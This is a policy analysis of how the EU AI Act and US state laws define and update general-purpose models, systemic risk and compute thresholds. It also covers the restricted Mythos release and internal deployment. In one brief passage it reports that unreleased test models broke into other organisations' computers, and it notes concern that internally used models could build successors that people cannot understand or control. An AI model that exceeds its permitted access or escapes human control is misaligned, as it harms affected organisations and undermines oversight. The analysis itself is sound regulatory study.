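The EU AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was 250 days after it was proposed. The European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May as the adoption date, which must be an error, because Parliament had not yet voted by then.

Eight months is quick for EU legislation, and a deadline helps explain the speed. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 unless legislators changed the date first. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected to agree in late April but were still arguing over Annex I, the list of products covered by EU safety law. They eventually beat the deadline by six days. A poor definition of "general-purpose AI model" creates no comparable deadline, so correcting it could take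 much longer.

The June vote was also less open than the formal procedure suggests. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) describes "informal contacts" in which the institutions had already settled the text. Two political groups had tabled fourteen further amendments, but members would have voted on these only if they had first accepted a procedural motion. Parliament adopted only the compromise, so anyone who wanted different wording had to persuade the negotiators before May.

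### What the amendment changed

The lawmakers changed the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added two other definitions. The change matters because an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The old definition covered components that fulfil a "safety function" and components whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not define "safety function". The European Parliament and Council thought this could make too many systems high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. For example, software that only shortens the wait for a lift has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger the passengers.

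The two additions define small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", which are companies that have just outgrown that class. Both definitions refer to recommendations that the Commission wrote for other purposes. The Commission may therefore be able to change the definitions indirectly by revising the recommendations, if courts take the Act to mean the latest version of each.

Article 5, which lists forbidden practices, gained two bans. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A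 person or company using the system breaks the law only by using it to make such material.

Neither the bans nor the new wording on safety components appears in the European Commission's summary of its proposal, so Parliament and the Council seem to have added them later. The first ban covers "nudification", which Hacker and colleagues had cited as a serious harm that the definition of systemic risk misses. Lawmakers banned the product directly instead of widening that definition, and the ban applies to a small image generator as much as to a frontier model. This was probably the better solution, because a wider definition would also have changed the duties of every provider of a model with systemic risk.

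The amendment also introduced two contested terms without defining them. A recital allows "red-teaming" to check whether a system can produce child abuse material, although the Act's main testing duty still refers to "adversarial testing". A new annex, which lists types of AI system for the bodies that certify them, has a category for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI".

### What it left alone

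The lawmakers reopened the definition of "safety component" but left those of general-purpose AI models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk unchanged. They also left Article 51 as it was, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They could have reopened the other definitions too, but the Commission had presented the package as a way to simplify the Act and solve practical problems.

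The amendment kept the wording of the definition of a general-purpose model but slightly widened its legal effect. If a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot, with some exceptions. The amendment extends this to cases where two companies in the same group make the model and the chatbot. If the underlying model falls outside the definition, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot instead.

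Postponing duties can have a similar effect. The amendment keeps most of the test for high-risk systems but delays the duties that follow from it. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. Until then, a company whose system meets the definition may have very few duties as a result.

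### Delegated acts: the numbers but not the words

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds for systemic risk and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The only number in the article is 10^25 FLOP, so that is the threshold the Commission would change. The Commission could also add a benchmark score as another sign of high-impact capabilities. It is less clear whether it could stop using compute as a criterion altogether, since its power is to amend and supplement.

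Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also change the Annex XIII criteria for designating models. It might, for instance, give more weight to a model's autonomy and less to its number of business users.

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission first consults experts from each member state. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can object within three months, and either can extend this period by another three months. If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 February 2027, for example, it would normally take effect in early May, or in early August after an extension. It could take effect sooner if both institutions said they would not object. They can only accept or reject the act, so if Parliament preferred a different number, it would have to reject the Commission's and hope the Commission then adopted a better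 one.

This power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but thresholds the Commission has already changed would stay changed.

The Commission cannot use delegated acts to change the definitions of general-purpose AI models in Article 3(63) or systemic risk in Article 3(65). Article 97 lists every provision that the Commission may change or supplement through delegated acts, and neither definition is on the list. EU treaty law also limits such acts to the "non-essential" parts of a law. In 2026 the lawmakers gave the Commission two new delegated powers, one to limit duplicate rules for AI in regulated products and the other to update the annex for certifying bodies, but neither covers Article 3.

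If the Commission lowered the threshold for systemic risk to 10^24 FLOP, the large version of the protein model ESM3 would exceed it. Its developer would still have no new duties unless ESM3 was also a general-purpose model.

As of the July 2026 text, the Commission had not used its power to change the compute threshold. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that prioritised reviewing the threshold that year and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one.

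### Guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission can revise its guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council, so it could drop the language criterion, change the 10^23 test or adjust the one-third rule for modified models. But guidelines only state how the Commission reads the Act. If it announced that every protein model was general-purpose, a developer could argue in court that Article 3(63) requires a model to be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and might win.

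Companies have more influence over the Code of Practice. The AI Office reviews it at least every two years, so the current version is due for review by July 2027. The European Commission says it will invite signatories to sign any updated text, and that they can withdraw at any time. So if the AI Office added discrimination to the four named risks, a provider that disliked the change could decline to sign. It would still have to comply with the Act and show that it does so in another way.

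The 2026 amendment makes the Code more securely voluntary. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure. The European Parliament and Council removed that power, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of compliance. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The change removes a procedural step, but also means that new wording in the Code cannot become binding on companies that refuse to sign it.

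### Reviews required by the Act

The Act also obliges the Commission to check at fixed times whether parts of it need changing. These reviews, on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, mostly concern other matters:

- Every year, the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses and the list of forbidden practices.
- By August 2028, it must report on possible new high-risk areas, the transparency rules, the system of supervision and the powers of the AI Office.
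- By August 2029, it must evaluate the Act as a whole and, where appropriate, propose amendments.
- By August 2031, it must assess how well the authorities have enforced the Act.

None of these reviews specifically covers the definitions of a general-purpose model or systemic risk. Only one mentions general-purpose models, and it covers standards for their energy efficiency. The Commission could examine the definitions in its 2029 evaluation, and it has a general duty to propose amendments when technology makes them necessary. But if it waited until August 2029 to propose new wording and the legislators took between eight months and three years to adopt it, the change would arrive between 2030 and 2032, at least six years after negotiators settled the current wording in December 2023.

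A duty to review a provision can help to get it changed, but does not guarantee a change. The recitals of the 2026 amendment mention the yearly review of forbidden practices when they introduce the ban on nudification. The spread of nudification tools was surely the main reason for the ban, but the Commission already had to consider each year whether the list of forbidden practices was long enough. Nobody has to review Article 3(63) each year.

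### What the Court of Justice could do

The Court of Justice cannot reword a definition, but its interpretation overrides the Commission's. A provider could ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision that designates its model as having systemic risk or fines the company. The General Court would normally hear the case first, and the loser could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. National judges can also refer questions to the Court of Justice, for example when a developer and its customer disagree about which of them is the provider. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so such disputes have had little time to develop.

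A Court ruling could settle what counts as a "distinct task", which no delegated act can do. But companies could find a ruling hard to plan for, because the Court normally treats its interpretation as what the text meant from the start. A developer that had relied on the Commission's guidelines might learn that its model had been general-purpose for years. The Commission would have trouble justifying a large fine in that case, but the developer would still need to update its documentation.

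### California's yearly review

California has the regular review of definitions that the EU lacks. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which is part of SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether and how to update three definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and new ones every year after that. For each definition, the law also states what it is supposed to achieve:

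| Term | Whom or what it should cover |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | Well-resourced frontier developers |

Stating these aims makes it easier to judge whether a definition still works. If 200 models exceed 10^26 operations and only ten of them are near the frontier, the threshold no longer serves the law's stated aims. But as models improve, the same aims will usually lead a review to raise the threshold so that the rules keep to "the frontier". Raising it releases older models from the rules, even though the legislators also worried about models behind the frontier.

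The department must also consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply to it, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favour training compute as the measure, partly because a model can't be tested for dangerous capabilities before it exists. So the department will probably find it easier to recommend a different compute threshold than a different kind of measure.

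The department must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation defines the same term, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

The review does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so it will not address the gap over stolen model weights. The department's work might still draw attention to that gap.

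The department cannot change any definition. It reports to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill and send it to the governor. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first report was due. SB 53 leaves the decision to elected politicians, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have given it to a state board. In August 2026, the entry for California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports showed that the department had not yet filed the first report.

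New York and Illinois also put their definitions in statutes, so changing them takes a new law. This can happen quickly. New York's amendment of the RAISE Act took 80 days from introduction to signature, less time than Parliament and the Council normally have just to object to a delegated act. But the governor and the legislature had already negotiated the changes, and the old definitions had not yet taken effect. Companies with compliance programmes built around the old wording would have had more reason to resist the change.

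### A definition that ended with one signature

Executive Order 14110 was the least durable of these texts. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 without needing a vote, consultation or objection period. This ended the federal definitions of "dual-use foundation model" and "AI red-teaming" after less than fifteen months, and Trump did not replace them that day. A later president could revoke the 2026 order on "covered frontier models" just as easily.

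The three state laws still use the order's figure of 10^26 operations, and changing it in all three would take three separate acts of legislation.

### Speed, legitimacy and predictability

The usual argument for slow procedures is that definitions determine who has legal duties, so the people who change them should be answerable to the public, and opponents should have a chance to object. Legislation meets both conditions. Delegated acts weaken these safeguards, because officials write them and elected politicians can only veto them. Guidelines weaken them further. An elected president issues an executive order, but can do so alone, without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

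Slow procedures also help companies plan. A large training run can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer needs to know beforehand which rules will apply to the result. The objection period for a delegated act gives developers some warning. By contrast, the Commission raised its compute test for general-purpose models tenfold in about three months. This covered fewer models, so few providers had reason to complain. Lowering it tenfold as quickly could have imposed duties on some providers for models they had already trained.

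In practice, speed has depended as much on political will as on procedure. When the amendment took effect in July 2026, the Commission had had the power to change the 10^25 threshold for almost two years and had not used it. In the last eight months of that period, Parliament and the Council rewrote dozens of other provisions through ordinary legislation, which is supposed to be slower. They faced a deadline and complaints from companies. By contrast, an outdated threshold is mostly a problem for the providers it wrongly includes, and they can ask the Commission for an exception.

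The quick procedures work much better for updating numbers than for settling what words mean. Officials can replace 10^25 with a higher figure without reconsidering the law's purpose, but the disagreement over ESM3 is about the terms "generality" and "distinct tasks". The Commission could give its view on those terms within a few months by revising the guidelines, though a developer that disagreed could go to court. Only the legislators can remove that uncertainty in advance, and the Act sets no deadline for anyone to ask them to.

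## Has the training-compute threshold kept up with the models?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold more easily than any of the definitions around it, but the threshold has not changed since negotiators chose it in 2023. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to recital 111, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning before release and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission wants the threshold to single out the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model that reaches it costs tens of millions of euros.

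Two trends have made the threshold less useful since then. Developers use ever more compute for their largest models, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. They also get more capability from the same compute, so some models below the threshold now outperform older ones above it.

### One model, two thresholds

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls between the European and American thresholds. It has 405 billion parameters, so by the usual formula each training token takes about

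6 × (4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP

Dividing each threshold by this figure gives the number of tokens that would bring the model up to it:

10^25 ÷ (2.43 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 trillion tokens

10^26 ÷ (2.43 × 10^12) ≈ 41 trillion tokens

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. By that estimate, Meta passed the EU threshold about a quarter of the way through training and, in total, used 38% of the compute needed to reach the American one.

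A company that released such a model in the EU today would have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. In California, New York and Illinois, the model would not count as a frontier model, so the company would not have even the basic duties under those states' laws. The Commission will apply the EU rules to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, only from August 2027.

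Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it takes about 17 months to cross the tenfold gap between the thresholds. When President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, it was almost five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The first known model to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

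### How many models are above each line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP. Only two had an estimate above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 and found none. At least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23, the compute figure in the Commission's test for general-purpose models.

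That last number comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which also projects how many models will exceed 10^26. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a similar forecast for the EU threshold.

| Source | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 doubtful cases |
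| Epoch AI, count | 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, projection | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) |
| Epoch AI, projection | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |

Counts like these depend on what the researchers treat as a separate model. Epoch AI counts only new training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer built R1 by training V3 further. The projections also cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record. A regulator who counted every large model and every variant would get a higher number.

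The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision, and eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's video generator Veo 3, have no numerical estimate. Where a developer has published too little information, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

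Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. Their providers could report a figure below the threshold and still be within the 30% margin that the Commission allows. Three civil society groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

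### The campaign for a higher number

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their companies. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French developer Mistral AI, one of them just above the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. They also wanted to add a way to rebut the presumption, although Article 52 already lets a provider contest its classification.

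The effect of raising the threshold depends heavily on the new number. Epoch AI's list has numerical estimates for 25 models. Doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^25 would have put nine of them below it, including Mistral Large but not its successor, Mistral Large 2. Adopting the American figure would have put all but Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 below the threshold. GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had come out only months earlier, would have fallen below it.

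The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader simplification of EU digital rules. That preference helps explain why the 2026 amendment did not change the threshold.

In February 2026 the Commission's internal list of priorities included the review of the threshold, though LexisNexis reported that the top item was procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

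Little has visibly changed since. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose remit includes classifying models. The amended text of July 2026 kept the figure of 10^25. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement at the end of that month, does not mention a new threshold. Neither does Uuk's summary of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, although the Board reviewed recent technological developments.

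### Ordinary models above the line

GPT-4, from March 2023, was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's capability score, which combines the results of many benchmarks, is 126 for GPT-4 and 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. A new model trained today with GPT-4's compute and abilities would not be among the most advanced, but the Act would still presume that it was.

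The company could contest this, but it would have all the duties in the meantime. The threshold is over-inclusive here in Schauer's sense, meaning that it covers a case its purpose does not, and it becomes more so each year as frontier models advance.

Having more models above the threshold also means more work for regulators. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit stays that size, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about three to nine models per staff member by the end of 2028. Many of those models would come from the same few providers and share safety documents, so the workload would grow more slowly than the number of models. But the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose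 AI models under AI Act*, and those are hard to hold for many models at once.

The American threshold of 10^26 will run into the same difficulty later. Epoch AI thinks so many models could exceed it within a few years that it becomes hard to administer. The state laws are partly protected because they reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Capable models below the line

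The opposite error is harder to measure because companies rarely publish the training compute of their smaller models, but there is strong evidence that such models have become very capable. Epoch AI gives two small models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and xAI's Grok-3 mini, capability scores of about 140, well above GPT-4's 126. It considers three earlier small models from OpenAI (o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) likely to be below 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 nano is also below that threshold, it outperforms GPT-4, which is above it.

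More training compute also gives a model less of an advantage than it once did. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and its estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP made it the largest known training run, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had found. Those competitors use a great deal of compute on experiments to find the best way to train a model, and the formula for the final training run's compute does not count those experiments.

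#### Better algorithms

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. If that rate held from December 2023 to December 2026, developers could now match a 10^25 model of 2023 with about

10^25 ÷ 2^(36/16) ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a fifth of the EU threshold. The Reason Foundation, which broadly supports California's law, warns that a fixed threshold will miss such models while still catching older, inefficient ones.

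Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level.

These are costs of using a model, so they are only indirect evidence about training. Cheaper chips and better software for running models also reduce them. But models that are cheap to run tend to use fewer parameters per token, which, by the formula, means less training compute for the same amount of data.

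#### Distillation

A developer can also use a large model to teach a small one, the method that New York's original law tried to cover. Suppose that a model using a trillion parameters for each token writes a trillion tokens of training text, and the developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. At two operations per parameter for each token written and six for each token learned, the compute is

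- Writing the text: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training the small model: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The small model's official total is about a fifth of the EU threshold, even if the large model that generated its training data took 10^26 FLOP to train. Recital 111 mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Without the large model, the small one might need far more training to become as good, so the official total can greatly understate the compute that went into its abilities.

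#### More computation during use

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before they answer. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^16 to write 100,000. The longer attempt can solve problems that the shorter one can't, but neither adds to training compute. A provider could give users a higher token limit after release, which would make the model more capable without changing its training compute. Because capability can rise this way, Epoch AI declined to infer o1's training compute from its benchmark scores. The extra training that teaches a model to reason does count toward the threshold.

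### Up or down?

Correcting these errors would require opposite changes. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep the class limited to the most advanced models, but lower it to keep catching models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it, because the definition changes as the most advanced models improve, though Hacker and colleagues object that older models stay just as dangerous.

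Raising the threshold by the right amount is also hard. If it had risen fivefold a year from December 2023, in line with the long-run trend in training compute, it would now be 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than twice the estimate for Grok 4, which was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, so the threshold would cover no model with a published compute estimate.

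The European Commission has mentioned another possibility, adding thresholds alongside the existing one. For example, a benchmark score could identify efficient models that a compute threshold misses, though only after they have been trained.

### The threshold as a first filter

The best defence of the threshold is that it was only meant to be a simple first filter. Even some of its critics accept compute in that role. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) prefer to regulate according to how a company trained a model and what people use it for. They compare large models to pickup trucks and small ones to compact Fiats, and argue that trucks driven carefully through a city at 10 miles per hour are less dangerous than Fiats driven by inexperienced teenagers at 90. But they concede that high compute may be a useful trigger for closer scrutiny.

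The AI Act relies less on a compute threshold than the state laws do. The state definitions do not apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the AI Act, a model with high-impact capabilities is classed as having systemic risk whatever its compute, and the threshold only determines when the law presumes those capabilities. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider must therefore come forward once it knows that the model it is building will rank among the most advanced. But a provider whose model is below the threshold has to make that judgement itself, and Article 51 names no benchmark or score for making it.

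The threshold has also covered leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which were on Epoch AI's list. There is no sign that a frontier developer has avoided the EU's rules by staying below 10^25. So far, the threshold has mostly misclassified models behind the frontier.

Designation is supposed to deal with models that pose systemic risks despite falling below the threshold. The European Commission accepts that such a model can pose these risks because of its reach or its "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through longer tasks. In its answers on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

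There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model as having systemic risk. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of such models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but it does not appear to have published one. Its enforcement announcement of July 2026 links to guidelines, codes and a template, but not to a list.

The AI Office has evidently formed a view of which providers have models with systemic risk. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked those providers additional questions. But without a public list, outsiders can't tell whether a provider has successfully contested its classification, or whether the Commission has classified a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

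The Commission was also slow to prepare this second route. In an internal note of February 2026, it gave the systemic-risk criteria a low priority, and the Scientific Panel, which can alert it to a model that deserves designation, did not meet until the summer. Delay matters most for models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that since January the best of these have been only four months behind the best closed models. The duties that come with designation begin when the Commission informs the provider, and by then people may already have downloaded the model.

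## Did the definitions cover restricted release, internal use and autonomous agents?

Most of a provider's duties under the AI Act depend on "placing on the market", which is when the provider first supplies a model commercially in the EU. This suits a company that trains a model, tests it and then sells it to the public. In 2026 some of the most capable models did not follow that sequence. Anthropic gave one only to selected organisations, and models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing broke into other organisations' computers.

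The EU AI Act's definition of placing a model on the market doesn't require a public release. Pistillo (2025) analyses the definition in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Under Article 3(9), placing on the market is the "first making available" of a model on the EU market. Article 3(10) describes making available as supply for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. These texts set no minimum number of customers, so giving a single company in the EU access could be enough.

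### Claude Mythos Preview and its selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, reports that the model had apparently found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, and was the only model to complete all 32 at least once.

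Anthropic shared Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing so that software makers could fix the flaws before attackers found them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the inner circle was made up of 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also had access.

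The definition of systemic risk fit Mythos well. Recital 110 and the Code's list of named risks both include offensive cyber capabilities, and Mythos was ahead of its competitors at such tasks. CMS sees little realistic doubt that Mythos would be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

It was less clear that Anthropic had placed Mythos on the EU market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because the model was not on the market. CMS also questioned whether the EU had any authority over the model at that point.

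On a broader reading of the wording, Anthropic arguably supplied Mythos for use on the EU market if engineers in the European offices of Apple, Microsoft or Amazon used it. The argument grew stronger once ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained access. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, says ENISA had to petition Anthropic for weeks to get it.

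Anthropic could have replied that helping a public agency is not a commercial activity, or that the whole programme was a test. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on this exemption. But Glasswing's members were using Mythos to repair real products, which looks more like ordinary use than a test.

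Others, such as Farrell (2026) in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argue that the Act applies well before release, from pre-training onwards, if the provider plans to offer the model in the EU. The Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with pre-training supports this, as does the duty to notify the Commission early. But a regulator would then have to show that the provider planned to offer the model there, and Anthropic had announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available.

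#### What the AI Office could have done

A clear answer on the market question would have changed little in April. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its power to obtain access to a model for evaluation began the same day, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Until then, the AI Office depended on providers' cooperation. It was in regular contact with Anthropic, which had signed the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not say whether those talks covered Mythos.

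POLITICO asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was discussing the model with Anthropic, but had not been able to test it.

The British experience suggests that the definition was not the main obstacle. The UK has no comparable law and its AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill, yet the institute published its test results within six days of Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder attributes this to money, expertise and relationships. The institute has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July, but only 38 in its AI safety team. CEPS likewise argues that the legal text mostly covers models such as Mythos, and that the EU lacks the means to evaluate dangerous cyber abilities itself.

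The meaning of "placing on the market" has mattered more since August, because the Commission's new powers are of little use against a model that has not been placed on the EU market. A company could respond to a demand for access by arguing that it had not supplied the model to anyone in the EU. That argument would be much weaker if the company later released a version there with stronger safeguards. CEPS describes Anthropic's Fable 5, which followed in June, as such a version of Mythos. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so offering Fable 5 in the EU would probably have placed the underlying model on the market.

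Even a model that is clearly on the market does not need official approval before release. Farrell points out that the AI Act requires an assessment before release for some high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, but not for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the Code, signatories decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Models that stay in-house

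Mythos had users outside Anthropic, but companies also use models that nobody else can access, sometimes for months before a release and sometimes permanently. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff could use for six months before the public could. These internal models are often a company's most capable. Researchers worry especially about companies using them to build the next models, which people might find hard to understand or control.

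The AI Act treats internal use of systems and models differently. Its rules on AI systems apply when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". They can therefore cover an AI system that a company uses only in its own European offices. For general-purpose models, however, the Act's scope clause mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and recital 97 says that the duties for models should apply once the models are on the market.

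Pistillo nevertheless finds a route from internal use to the duties for models:

1. A company rarely uses a bare model. To do useful work, such as automating research, the model needs tools, data and computing resources, and together with these it forms an AI system.
2. When the company's staff in the EU start using that system, the company puts it into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
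4. The provider therefore has the duties for the model as well, although nobody outside the company can use it.

Pistillo also considers a shorter route, reading "commercial activity" so broadly that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. But Pistillo accepts the objection that this would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

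#### The exceptions for internal processes and research

Recital 97 limits the longer route. The duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. As The Decoder describes the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. A model that screens a company's job applicants in Paris would probably count, while one that summarises the minutes of staff meetings probably wouldn't.

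AI research is a harder case. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write training code for its next chatbot, which it will sell in the EU. The company could argue that the model was not "essential" because its engineers would have written the code without it, only more slowly. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which is built on Gemini models, has already made training those models more efficient.

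A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo concludes that the Act applies to internal use unless the model meets this strict condition. A model that also helps the legal department would not meet it. Without this reading, the Act could apply when a company uses a weak, specialised system internally but not when it uses its most powerful general-purpose model internally.

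Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare), also warns companies against assuming that the Act does not apply to what they keep in-house.

#### The case against coverage

The contrary view is that the duties to evaluate a model, protect it and report serious incidents apply only once the model has been released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, bases this view on three definitions: a provider is someone who places a model on the market, placing on the market means first supplying the model in the EU, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and development before then. The article regards this as a structural gap in a law written with finished models in mind.

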